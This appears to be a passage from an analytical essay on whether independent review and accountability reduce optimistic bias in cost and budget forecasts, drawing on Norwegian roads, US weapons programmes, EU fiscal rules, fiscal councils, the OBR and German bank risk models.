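Odeck and colleagues found that cost estimates for smaller road projects had not improved. The average overrun on projects below 50 million kroner was 10.9 per cent before 2000 and 11.4 per cent afterwards, in samples of 578 and 304. For projects between 50 and 100 million kroner, the average rose from 6.6 to 7.4 per cent. Only estimates for projects above 100 million kroner improved, from an average overrun of 9.4 per cent to an underrun of 3.8 per cent. A general change in construction prices is therefore unlikely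 to explain that improvement.

But many projects above 100 million kroner were too small for compulsory review, and Odeck and colleagues report that overruns fell among these as well, which they call a spillover. The road administration estimated these projects in the same way as the largest ones and put them out to tender, but did neither for the smallest projects. The habits that review encouraged could therefore have spread from the largest projects to these.

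The same pattern would appear if the method had caused most of the improvement. Estimates improved where the agency used its fuller estimation process, whether or not a consultant checked the result, and stayed the same where it did not. Separating the two explanations would require projects that had outside review but kept the old method, and the road study has none. Odeck and colleagues also note that Norway's auditor general had pressed the road sector to control costs for decades, and that the road administration reorganised during the period. The auditor's pressure is also a form of accountability, but separate from the one that began in 2000.

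*Governance regimes* also cites earlier research in which the gap between the agencies' estimates and the consultants' narrowed steadily after the scheme began. The agencies may have learned to estimate better, or learned which figures the consultants would accept. In both cases, expecting a review would have changed the agencies' estimates before any consultant saw them, so counting only the consultants' corrections would understate the review's effect.

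### Costs that grow before the review

The cost review happens shortly before Parliament votes on a project, when politicians may have supported it for years. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, a 2025 report for Concept, bring together several studies of what happens before then. One of them measured the cost of Norwegian roads from three starting points:

- Final costs were 53 per cent above the figure at the project's first mention in Parliament, for 15 roads.
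- They were 38 per cent above the figure at which the project gained priority in the national transport plan, for 21 roads.
- They were 1 per cent above the agency's approved budget, normally the P50, for 31 roads.

The final estimates were nearly unbiased, but the earlier ones that got the projects into the queue were far too low. A low early estimate can still help a project's supporters, because the accurate one comes when the project has become hard to stop. Volden says in a presentation that early studies function as a sales pitch.

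In the mid-2000s, the government tried to deal with this by adding an earlier review, in which outside consultants check the benefits as well as the costs before the cabinet chooses which solution to develop. In 27 projects that went through both reviews, the estimated cost still rose by an average of 43 per cent between them, after adjustment for inflation. Some of the increase came from changes to the projects rather than poor estimates, but the cabinet had still chosen a solution based on a figure that was much too low.

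In 2017 the finance ministry set stricter rules for the period between the two reviews. Each project now has a cost target and a log that should record every change to its content or cost, the reason for the change and who decided it. Welde and colleagues studied 20 road, rail, building and digital projects under these rules and found that estimates ended up an average of 3 per cent above the target. A separate study of 12 projects found that costs fell by 3 per cent between the reviews.

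The 2017 rules are in one respect stronger evidence for accountability than the reform of 2000, because they did not come with a new way of estimating costs. They made officials keep to a figure and explain departures from it, and people Welde and colleagues interviewed said this had a disciplining effect. But the 3 per cent above target isn't comparable with the earlier 43 per cent, because the targets in the study date from some time after the cabinet chose a solution, when planners knew more about the project. Agencies can also hit a target by building less. Several of the 12 projects became cheaper because they became smaller, and Welde and colleagues did not measure the effect on benefits. The logs were also patchy and often did not record who had made a decision.

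### Sweden and the companies outside the scheme

Sweden reformed its transport planning in 2013 without giving its finance ministry a similar role. *Governance regimes* compares the Norwegian and Swedish systems using official documents and ten interviews. In Sweden, consultants who check estimates report to the Transport Administration, which plans and builds the projects. A separate government agency, Transport Analysis, reviews cost-benefit calculations, but Sweden has no equivalent of the Norwegian cost review.

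Eliasson found that Swedish projects overran by an average of 4 per cent after the go-ahead, almost exactly the Norwegian figure against the P50. If outside review were essential, the Swedish estimates should be clearly more biased at that stage. Early estimates were too low in Sweden as well. The two countries differ in who reviews the final estimate, but both use stochastic estimation. Swedish planners applied a version of it to more than 300 projects when they prepared the national plan for 2010 to 2021.

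This comparison favours method over review, but the data are too weak to settle the question. The Norwegian figure covers defence, building and digital projects as well as transport. *Governance regimes* also cites research that found continuing overruns in Sweden, but says that credible records of final costs are hard to establish there.

The Norwegian state road company Nye Veier, founded in 2015, is exempt from the finance ministry's cost review and arranges its own checks. Welde and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which costs rose by about 10 per cent during construction both at Nye Veier and at the road administration, which must go through the review. This again gives no sign that the ministry's consultants limit cost increases. But Nye Veier also has more freedom to choose and redesign its projects, and its estimates still face some scrutiny because its agreements with the transport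 ministry cover how it checks them.

*Governance regimes* concludes that Norway avoids overruns partly by raising budgets in anticipation of higher costs. That is a fair criticism of the claim that the scheme has made projects cheaper, but it matters less if the aim is an accurate estimate, because a budget that was too low has to rise to become accurate. Projects overran the P50 by an average of 4.4 per cent, which suggests that Norwegian budgets have not risen beyond what projects actually cost.

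Realistic estimates have had less effect on which projects go ahead. *Governance regimes* cites research on road investment in which neither costs nor benefits seemed to influence the choice of projects in Norway, while the ratio of benefits to costs had some influence in Sweden. In both countries, politicians still found ways to build projects whose costs exceeded their benefits. Norwegian projects that began as local deals over road tolls and transport funding still had to pass the reviews, but several levels of government had already committed to the projects by then.

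## US weapons programmes: independent estimates under a legal cost limit

The Pentagon has had independent cost estimators since the early 1970s, and since 1982 it has had to tell Congress when the cost of a major weapon rises past a legal limit. Weapons still tend to cost more than planned, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that accountability removes bias.

### The estimators and the law

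The military service that wants a weapon, such as the Air Force, estimates the weapon's cost. The main decision comes at Milestone B, when the Pentagon authorises full development and sets the baseline from which it measures later cost growth. Before that decision, an office that answers to the Secretary of Defense rather than the service prepares or reviews an estimate.

McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, explains that estimators rely largely on the actual costs of comparable past systems, usually one subsystem at a time. The difficulty is choosing the right comparisons.

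The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 strengthened the independent office, which became Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), with a Senate-confirmed director. But the official who approves a programme can still choose a figure other than CAPE's.

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 sets the legal limit. The Congressional Research Service describes two levels of breach. A significant breach occurs when unit cost rises 15 per cent above the current baseline or 30 per cent above the original one, and the Pentagon must report it to Congress. A critical breach occurs at 25 per cent above the current baseline or 50 per cent above the original. The Pentagon must then end the programme unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security and matters more than whatever the Pentagon will cut to pay for it.

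The 2009 act made this second step stricter. The Pentagon must now withdraw the programme's most recent milestone approval even if it lets the programme continue. A new office must also explain what went wrong, as part of a 60-day review (RAND, 2012). The Pentagon, which wanted the weapon, still decides whether the programme continues.

### Cost growth before and after 1969

McNicol works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, and did the study under contract to the Pentagon. It covers 156 completed programmes that passed Milestone B between fiscal years 1965 and 2009. McNicol compared each weapon's final unit cost with its baseline, after removing inflation and adjusting for changes in the number bought. Unit costs rose by at least 50 per cent in 43 programmes, including 14 in which they at least doubled. They fell in 28 programmes.

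The table gives average cost growth by the rules and budget conditions at the time of approval, with the number of programmes in brackets.

| Fiscal years of approval | Tight budgets | Ample budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 74% (16) | none |
| 1970–1982 | 37% (49) | 13% (6) |
| 1983–1989 | 34% (11) | 20% (29) |
| 1990–1993 and 2001–2009 | 40% (15) | 2% (11) |
| 1994–2000 | 31% (19) | none |

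The improvement after 1969 followed reforms by David Packard, then the deputy defence secretary. But since 1964 the Pentagon had already required programmes to get the Secretary of Defense's approval to pass set milestones. The secretary's staff reviewed each programme first, using information that the military service supplied. Cost growth under those rules averaged 74 per cent.

Packard made the reviews more thorough and required more testing of new technology before full development. He also banned Total Package Procurement, a type of contract under which companies competed to develop and produce a weapon for a price fixed in advance. Nearly all of these contracts led to large cost increases and delays, even though a fixed price should penalise a company for bidding too low. The Pentagon dropped the ban in 1977. Three programmes approved in the mid-1980s used similar contracts, and their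 unit costs grew by 57, 70 and 123 per cent. McNicol attributes a substantial part of the improvement after 1969 to the contract ban. Stricter review probably helped too, but McNicol could not measure its effect separately.

McNicol calls the statistical results extraordinarily strong after adjustment for budget conditions and programme length. The direct comparison between 74 and 37 per cent is weaker evidence (p = 0.07), partly because the 74 per cent figure comes from only 16 programmes. There is stronger evidence that extreme cost growth became rarer. Costs grew by at least 134 per cent in three of those 16 programmes, compared with two of the 94 that the Pentagon approved in later periods of tight budgets (p = 0.02).

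Later reforms up to 2009 brought no further significant reduction in cost growth. McNicol attributes this to their leaving Packard's system largely intact. The later averages may also be too low, because the study leaves out unfinished programmes, including four from the late 1990s with very high cost growth. The 2 per cent average for 2003–2009 covers only 11 programmes that had finished by 2016, so it excludes slower ones.

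### Tight budgets and low estimates

Across the whole period, costs grew by an average of 42 per cent for programmes approved when budgets were tight and 15 per cent for those approved when money was plentiful. McNicol's explanation is that proposed weapons compete within the military services for a share of the budget before they reach Milestone B, and a low estimate helps a proposal more when there is less money to share.

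This fits the view that incentives drive the bias, since estimators had much the same methods whether funding was tight or ample. It also suggests that independent review did not fully counteract the pressure. But selection could produce some of the same pattern even if no one deliberately skewed an estimate. The Pentagon started 6.3 programmes a year when funding was tight and 8.5 when it was ample, and Eliasson and Fosgerau showed for transport that stricter selection makes unbiased estimates look more biased.

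Cost growth also depended on budgets after approval. In most of the periods after 1969, costs grew by an average of 15 per cent in programmes that began and finished while money was tight, and by 45 per cent in those that began in a tight period and continued into an ample one. Some of the latter probably had unrealistic baselines from the start and got the missing money once it was available. Others may have begun as modest designs, with the services adding features later.

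The Pentagon's records help separate these causes. For 20 years from 1989, its analysts recorded how much cost growth came from decisions to buy a more capable weapon and how much from what they called mistakes. McNicol applied their findings to 45 programmes approved between 1987 and 2002, whose costs grew by 37 per cent on average. About 12 percentage points came from added capability and at most 4 from poor management and outside events. That leaves about 21 points for baselines that were unrealistic from the start, which is the best available estimate of the bias.

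### Evidence since the 2009 reform

The services' estimates have moved closer to those of the independent office. In a 2016 talk reported in Breaking Defense's *New ICBMs Could Cost Way Above $85B*, Jamie Morin, then CAPE's director, said that the services' figures had often been 7 or 8 per cent below CAPE's but were now typically 2 or 3 per cent below. For the B-21 bomber, the Air Force's estimate was higher than CAPE's, and the Pentagon told the Air Force to budget for the higher amount.

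A smaller gap between two estimates doesn't show that either is right. If the old gap was 7 or 8 per cent and unrealistic baselines added 21 per cent to costs, always using CAPE's figure would have removed only about a third of the error. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different programmes, but it suggests the independent estimators were also too optimistic.

Actual costs also seemed to be under better control for a time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, said that most cost growth in current programmes had occurred at least five years earlier (summarised in Liang, 2016, *GAO issues annual report on selected weapon programs*). HSToday reported a later GAO finding that cost estimates rose by 4 per cent between 2018 and 2019, mainly because the Pentagon decided to buy more weapons.

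The 2009 reform may have contributed to the low cost growth that followed. However, Congress capped spending in 2011, and McNicol's results suggest that cost growth stays low while money is tight and appears when budgets recover. If so, cost growth would have stayed low for a few years after 2011 even if baselines were no more realistic than before.

The latest figures are worse. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 46 of 72 major programmes reported higher costs than a year earlier, with increases totalling $122 billion. Another 16 reported lower costs, with decreases totalling $47 billion. Unbiased estimates should rise about as often as they fall. However, some of the increase comes from larger orders, including one for aircraft carriers.

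### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the US nuclear missile kept in underground silos. The Air Force first estimated the cost at $62.3 billion. CAPE made its own estimate in 2016 and, unusually, gave both a low and a high figure. Published figures for Sentinel are easy to confuse because some include future inflation and others do not.

| Estimate | Without future inflation | With future inflation |
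|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2015 | not reported | $62.3 billion |
| CAPE low, 2016 | $61 billion (2016 prices) | $85 billion |
| CAPE high, 2016 | about $100 billion (2016 prices) | about $140 billion |
| Approved baseline, 2020 | about $78 billion (2020 prices) | $95.8 billion |
| CAPE, 2024 | $140.9 billion (apparently 2020 prices) | not reported |

The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from Arms Control Today's *New ICBM Replacement Cost Revealed* (2017). For the 2020 baseline, The Washington Times (2026) gives $78 billion and Inside Defense gives $95.8 billion. The difference is probably due to inflation.

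Morin said publicly in 2016 that the cost was unusually uncertain. The country had not built such a missile for decades, and many of the old cost records were gone, partly because the Pentagon had stopped collecting cost data on many programmes in the 1990s. Unlike the Air Force, CAPE had obtained data on a Navy missile. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief buyer, also wrote of "significant uncertainty about program costs", according to Arms Control Today's *Price Tag Rising for Planned ICBMs*. He nevertheless approved the next stage using CAPE's low figure, which was still 37 per cent above the Air Force's.

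Full development of Sentinel began in September 2020. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group critical of the programme, notes that CAPE made its second independent estimate of Sentinel's lifetime cost that year. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GAO still considered Sentinel on cost in 2023, though about a year late. In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress of a critical breach, with cost growth of 37 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%* reports that the review that followed raised that figure to 81 per cent. Fortune (2024) gives the same increase per missile, from $118 million to $214 million in 2020 prices.

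CAPE's high estimate of $140 billion included future inflation, but the $140.9 billion figure from 2024 apparently does not. In 2020 prices, CAPE's high estimate would be roughly $108 billion, so the 2024 figure is about 30 per cent above it. The similarity between the two original figures is therefore not evidence that Kendall ignored an accurate estimate.

CAPE's warning also concerned a different risk from the one that caused most of the cost growth. Morin said that the gap between the high and low estimates came mostly from assumptions about how fast labour costs would rise. The Department of Defense later found that most of the growth was in the launch facilities and command centres. For instance, the Air Force had planned to reuse Minuteman's communications cables, but Federation of American Scientists researchers later reported that it would have to replace them all. A budget based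 on CAPE's high figure would have been much closer to the eventual cost, but nobody appears to have predicted where most of the growth would come from.

Bill LaPlante, who held Kendall's former responsibilities by 2024, conceded that what the Pentagon knew in 2020 was "insufficient in hindsight to have a high-quality cost estimate". The Independent's *New Sentinel nuclear warhead program is 81% over budget* reports that LaPlante decided to continue the programme because of the risks of not modernising the nuclear force. He withdrew the 2020 development approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. The Pentagon did not publish a report on its six-month review, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, so outsiders cannot check how seriously it considered the alternatives.

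Sentinel's cost is still uncertain. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reports an Air Force estimate of at least $141 billion and puts the first test flight in March 2028, about four years late. The Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, which makes it even harder to threaten to cancel Sentinel.

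### Cancellations and new baselines

Other programmes have survived critical breaches too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon recertified six together in 2010, including the F-35 fighter and a Navy destroyer. If officials expect the Pentagon to certify any weapon it considers important, they have little reason to fear the legal consequences of a low estimate. McNicol adds that an underfunded programme that makes reasonable technical progress may eventually get its money ahead of more honestly budgeted programmes.

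The Pentagon cancelled 58 of the 311 programmes in McNicol's database, or almost one in five. It cancelled 2.3 a year when procurement budgets were falling fast and 0.68 a year at other times, so a shortage of money seems to matter a great deal. Cancellation can also come very late. The Space Force cancelled a new control system for GPS satellites in April 2026, after 13 years and more than $7 billion, because it doubted that the system would be ready when needed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) explains that programmes pass their early reviews on optimistic assumptions partly because the Pentagon has to secure long-term funding before it understands what a weapon will involve.

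For more than 20 years the Pentagon could also avoid a breach by changing the baseline. Its internal cost limits were lower than the legal ones, so a programme usually crossed an internal limit first. The Pentagon could then raise the baseline before the increase was large enough to report to Congress. Congress ended this in 2005 by requiring comparison with the original baseline as well. But a programme that continues after a critical breach still gets a new baseline. Sentinel will get one when it next passes Milestone B, and could then finish "within budget" at nearly twice its 2020 cost. McNicol avoided this problem by always measuring from the first baseline.

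Some expensive programmes never come under the limit. The Nunn-McCurdy Act applies to major defence acquisition programmes, a legal category that excludes weapons on a faster route intended to take no more than five years. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 large programmes that use this route. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which is a common source of cost growth. One of them produced almost 10,000 augmented-reality headsets, which the Army has stored because they did not work well enough to use.

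## Government budget forecasts: fiscal rules and independent councils

Finance ministries, which checked other people's cost estimates in Britain and Norway, also forecast economic growth, tax revenue and the budget deficit. Governments use these forecasts to decide how much to spend. The forecasts also tend to be too optimistic. They are a useful test because a government has to pass a budget every year, whatever the forecast shows, so they avoid the selection effect that complicates the transport evidence.

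### Why an optimistic forecast helps

Ministers benefit from an optimistic budget forecast mostly through its growth forecast. Suppose a government collects 40 per cent of GDP (the value of everything the economy produces) in taxes. It plans three years of spending on the assumption that the economy will grow by 2 per cent a year, but it grows by only 1 per cent. After three years, GDP is about 3 per cent below plan. If spending has not changed, the lost tax revenue makes the deficit larger than forecast by roughly 1.2 per cent of GDP. The high forecast spared ministers from raising taxes or cutting spending when they wrote the budget. When the shortfall appears, they can blame events, or may have left office.

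*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compares official forecasts with results in 24 countries. For most of them, the data end in 2011. The table shows how far the budget balance fell short of the government's forecast, as a percentage of GDP.

| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 countries | 0.28 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
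| 17 European countries | 0.52 | 1.29 | 2.4 |

Because each country counts equally in these averages, the one-year figures imply that the seven countries outside Europe were slightly too pessimistic, by about 0.3 per cent of GDP. The financial crisis that began in 2008 inflates the averages because hardly anyone foresaw it, but European forecasts were generally too optimistic in earlier years too. Governments were especially optimistic during booms, which they expected to continue. European governments running deficits also forecast that their deficits would shrink within a year by nearly three times as much as they typically did.

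### The euro area's 3 per cent limit

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact limits budget deficits to 3 per cent of GDP. Only euro members face the threat of sanctions for exceeding the limit, which in practice has meant political pressure and embarrassment. Every year, each government sends the European Commission a budget forecast for at least the next three years. A government over the limit could therefore answer a warning by forecasting that its deficit would soon fall below 3 per cent, without doing much to reduce it.

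Many governments seem to have done this. Between 1999 and 2007, euro governments made only one two-year-ahead forecast of a deficit above 3 per cent. Euro countries exceeded the 3 per cent limit more often than European countries outside the euro, yet forecast that they would do so less often. Frankel and Schreger found that euro membership alone made no significant difference to optimism. But among countries already over the limit, euro governments' one-year forecasts were more optimistic than those of other governments by about 1.7 per cent of GDP, and their two-year forecasts by more than 2 per cent.

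These regression results don't establish that crossing the 3 per cent line itself made forecasts more optimistic. When Frankel and Schreger also allowed for optimism to rise with the size of a euro country's deficit, the separate effect of being over the limit shrank and was no longer significant. Governments almost never forecast deficits above 3 per cent, which is better evidence that they were responding to the limit itself.

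Private forecasters provide a further check, since they had little reason to care about the limit. In *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2016), Frankel and Schreger compared official forecasts with the average of private forecasts made within two months of them. Private forecasters predicted breaches of the limit that governments did not, and were usually right. Across the ten countries with enough two-year forecasts, governments were too optimistic by 1.06 per cent of GDP on average and private forecasters by 0.58 per cent, a little over half as much.

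Greece was an extreme case. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2 per cent of GDP the next year, below 1 per cent the year after, and a surplus in the third year. The actual deficit was between 4 and 5 per cent. The government again forecast steady improvement, and did so every year for the next decade.

Frankel and Schreger considered other reasons for optimism, such as ordinary psychology and a wish to impress voters or raise business confidence. None of these would explain why forecasts stop at exactly 3 per cent, so they concluded that governments were in effect gaming the pact.

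This counts against the claim that accountability removes bias. The pact introduced a limit and a threat of penalties, and forecasts became more optimistic where the limit mattered most. It gave governments a reason to report a low number and let them choose it. The American county supervisor who wanted a higher passenger forecast had a similar incentive, as do banks that estimate their own capital needs. A threshold can therefore increase bias if the organisation that must meet it also supplies the figures.

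### Chile's expert panels

Since 2000, Chile has had a budget rule that takes the most important assumptions away from the finance ministry. The rule applies to the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if the economy were at its long-run trend and copper, the country's main export, were at its long-run price. When copper is above that price, the government has to treat the extra revenue as temporary and save it.

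Such a rule is easy to evade if ministers can declare that a high copper price is permanent. Chile therefore has independent expert panels estimate the long-run trends in copper prices and GDP. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, Frankel argued that these panels, more than the rule itself, allowed Chile to run surpluses in good times and avoid over-optimistic official forecasts.

Chile's forecasting record is good, but it is weak evidence that the panels reduced bias. In 15 years of data, the budget balance was on average 0.86 per cent of GDP better than the government's one-year forecast. Private forecasters, who didn't have to use the panels' assumptions, were too pessimistic by almost the same amount, 0.94 per cent. Unexpectedly strong copper revenue could explain both errors. The government's growth forecasts were slightly too optimistic, by 0.35 percentage points, compared with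 0.09 for private forecasters.

Canada also uses independent forecasts, and its budget forecasts were too pessimistic as well. Frankel and Schreger cite research suggesting that its officials overestimated deficits between 1994 and 2004 to reduce the risk of missing a balanced-budget target. Odeck and colleagues suspected Norway's road administration of similar caution. In both cases, a stronger penalty for missing a target may have reversed the bias instead of removing it.

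### What fiscal councils do

Many governments have set up fiscal councils, which are non-partisan public bodies that scrutinise the budget. There were 39 at the end of 2016, according to *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Most had started work since 2007, many because EU law required them.

Councils differ in how much control they have over the forecast:

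- Some produce the forecast behind the budget, so the finance ministry no longer estimates its own prospects. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility does this. Beetsma and colleagues also describe the forecasts of long-established Belgian and Dutch councils as binding.
- Others assess the ministry's forecast and decide whether to endorse it. The ministry still makes the first estimate, but has to produce one that the council will accept.
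- Others only comment. They depend on publicity, sometimes with a "comply or explain" rule that makes the government give reasons for rejecting their advice.

A council's formal powers may differ from its influence. Frankel and Schreger found that no EU country legally required its government to use an independent forecast, so the Belgian and Dutch arrangements may have rested on custom. They also cite a study of Dutch budgets from 1958 to 2009 that found the plans unbiased on average.

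Independence from the national government isn't always enough to remove bias. Frankel and Schreger also cite research in which the European Commission's forecasts were no better than those of national governments and were subject to similar political influences.

### Whether councils reduce optimism

The first evidence on councils was encouraging. Among euro countries over the 3 per cent deficit limit, official forecasts in those with a council that made its own budget forecasts were less optimistic by 2.7 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 2.8 per cent two years ahead. But Frankel and Schreger warned that countries that care about honest forecasts may also be more likely to create councils.

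Beetsma and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing each of 27 EU countries with itself over time. In the raw averages, countries with a council were less optimistic about growth by just over 0.1 percentage points, and about the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) by about 0.7 per cent of GDP.

The regressions did not confirm that councils were responsible. Beetsma and colleagues made 14 estimates of a council's effect on optimism, seven for growth and seven for the primary balance. All 14 pointed towards less optimism, but only two were significant at the lenient 10 per cent level. Their main estimate for the primary balance was a reduction of 0.74 per cent of GDP, almost the same as the raw difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a reduction of about 1.8 to an increase of about 0.3, so councils may have a large effect, a small one or none.

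The evidence that councils reduce the size of errors, whatever their direction, is somewhat better. In the main estimate, councils reduced the typical error in primary balance forecasts by about 1 per cent of GDP, and six of the seven estimates were significant at the 10 per cent level or better. Growth forecasts showed no such effect. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that governments have less room to distort growth forecasts because many other organisations publish their own, while few outsiders have the information to forecast the budget.

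The clearest result was that a country's forecasts of the primary balance became more optimistic when its fiscal rules became stricter, a relationship significant at the 1 per cent level in the main estimate. This fits with governments gaming the 3 per cent limit, although Frankel and Schreger had found less optimism in euro countries with strong national rules. They mostly compared countries with one another, so lasting differences in political culture could have influenced their result. Comparing each country with itself over time is more convincing on this point, but it could still mislead if governments in trouble tighten their rules just as they predict an unusually strong recovery.

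Beetsma and colleagues described their findings inconsistently. Their conclusion says that councils "seem to eliminate" optimistic bias in budget forecasts, which is much stronger than their estimates justify. Their abstract says only that forecasts are "possibly less optimistic", and the journal version, *Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019), uses the same wording.

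Beetsma and colleagues also could not determine which kind of council works best. They tested features such as legal independence and protected funding, but none stood out, and the samples were small. *Improving Fiscal Performance Through Fiscal Councils*, an OECD working paper, concludes that making a council responsible for the economic forecast can reduce bias, but that having a council is not enough without lasting political commitment.

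### Growth forecasts beyond the next year

In the EU, forecasts for the coming year receive most of the scrutiny, but the largest errors are in forecasts for later years. By 2021, every EU country except Poland had a council that produced or assessed the economic forecast. Even so, *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes* (Larch, Malzubris and Busse, 2021) found that councils and the Commission repeatedly approved the forecast for the next year while judging those for later years too optimistic. The councils and the Commission published this criticism, but usually only their verdict on the next year had consequences.

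Between 1998 and 2019, economic growth in EU countries was on average about 1 percentage point lower than governments had forecast three years earlier. The average error is smaller without the most extreme results, such as those from the financial crisis, but remains large in several countries. Larch and colleagues, who work for the secretariat of the EU's fiscal advisory board, also found that governments that were more optimistic about growth three years ahead tended to spend more in the current year. Forecasting a strong economy makes the current one look weak by comparison, which helps justify extra spending.

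A lack of enforcement may not fully explain why bias survives in three-year forecasts. These forecasts are also harder to make, and Britain's experience suggests that forecasters with no budget to defend can be just as optimistic about the medium term.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The British government created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce the official economic and budget forecasts. The OBR's three independent members take full responsibility for the judgements in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), although government departments supply updated tax and spending forecasts for them to question. The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, so it gets regular feedback.

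Forecasts by Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) have still been biased. The OBR's 2025 evaluation, quoted by the financial news service MNI, found that it had underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points on average and overestimated it at longer horizons. The overestimate five years ahead averaged 0.7 points a year, according to the news site of WDEZ, a radio station. Other British forecasters' errors followed the same pattern.

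Frankel and Schreger used the gap between official and private forecasts to detect political optimism. By that measure the OBR shows little sign of it, because private forecasters, who had no budget to defend, were wrong in the same way. Private forecasters may partly follow the OBR, which would make the comparison less informative. But the simplest explanation is that the OBR made an honest mistake common among economists, which neither its independence nor an annual review corrected.

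Much of the error was in forecasts of productivity, or output per hour worked. After the financial crisis, the OBR kept expecting productivity growth to recover, and it acknowledges in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* that successive forecasts were too optimistic. In November 2017 it cut its forecast, expecting trend growth to reach only 1.2 per cent a year by the end of the forecast period. *Trend setters*, by the British think tank the Resolution Foundation, explains that the OBR had begun to give more weight to the years since the crisis. Much like a forecaster choosing a reference class, the OBR had to decide whether to rely more on the decades before 2008, which implied a recovery, or the years after, which did not, and past data alone could not settle which period was the better guide.

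The OBR cut its productivity growth forecast again in November 2025, by 0.3 percentage points according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* gives the new path as 0.7 per cent in 2026, rising to 1.0 per cent in 2030. A finance ministry would have had a strong reason to delay such a cut. The Resolution Foundation had calculated that a cut of only 0.2 points would leave a £14 billion hole in the public finances in 2029–30. Another think tank, IPPR, had argued in *Navigating in the fog* that a downgrade was premature because the evidence was so uncertain.

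Less than a year later, the Office for National Statistics found that its productivity figures had been wrong because its survey had increasingly overestimated the hours people worked (Taylor, 2026, *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*). The revised figures put growth in output per hour at 1.3 per cent a year between 2009 and 2019, up from 0.7 per cent. Some of the OBR's apparent optimism about productivity therefore came from errors in the data used to judge its forecasts. The correction doesn't explain the errors in the OBR's forecasts of total growth, because it changed the estimate of hours worked, not of output.

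The 2025 cut may prove too pessimistic. Taylor reports that output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, though one good year is weak evidence about a trend. Productivity growth did slow after the crisis, and Van Reenen (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the revised growth rate at about half the pre-crisis average.

An independent forecaster also has to accept some of the government's assumptions. The OBR bases its forecasts on stated government policy, even if ministers are likely to change it. In March 2024 it forecast borrowing of £87 billion for 2024–25, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the difference to higher inflation and interest rates, and to a large increase in departmental spending that the new government announced that autumn. A government that cannot alter the growth forecast can still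 improve the deficit forecast by announcing future restraint that it does not expect to deliver, though the March 2024 forecast doesn't show that ministers had deliberately planned too little spending.

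## Bank capital models: firms that estimate their own risk

Euro governments had to stay under a deficit limit and supplied the forecasts themselves. Large banks have been in a similar position since 2007. Regulators make them fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money rather than deposits or debt, so that shareholders bear losses first. Banks tend to want less capital than regulators do, because deposit insurance and possible bailouts shift some of the losses to others. Under current rules, a large bank can reduce its required capital by estimating that its borrowers are less likely to default.

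### How a lower estimate reduces required capital

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from many countries, sets the international standards. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, sorted loans into broad categories with fixed risk weights. A loan to a company counted in full, no matter how likely the company was to repay it. A bank could therefore lend to a risky company instead of a safe one and earn more interest without needing more capital.

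Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks replace the fixed weights with weights based on their own models. In the simpler version, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates other quantities, such as how much it would lose in a default. The required capital is then:

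capital = 8% × risk weight × loan amount

The table applies this to an unsecured loan of €10 million, using figures from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021). The lowest probability is the median in the paper's German data.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €519,000 |
| 0.49% | 73% | €585,000 |
| 0.54% | 76% | €609,000 |
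| No estimate (fixed weight) | 100% | €800,000 |

If the true probability is 0.54 per cent, a bank that reports 0.38 per cent saves €90,000 of capital on this one loan.

Under Basel II, banks needed their supervisors' approval to use a model. They had to show that they had used it internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined it and withheld approval until they were satisfied. Afterwards, the bank had to check the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults. On paper, this review was independent, because banks did not choose their supervisors the way companies often choose their auditors.

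### German loans under old and new rules

Of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied to use their own risk models, mostly the largest. They moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, these banks estimated default probabilities for loans under both the old and new rules, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans in approved portfolios. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. The table gives averages for 2008 to 2012.

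| | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 59,000 | 237,985 |
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The estimates were too low by about 0.8 percentage points where they affected capital, and slightly too high where they did not. *The limits of model-based regulation* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

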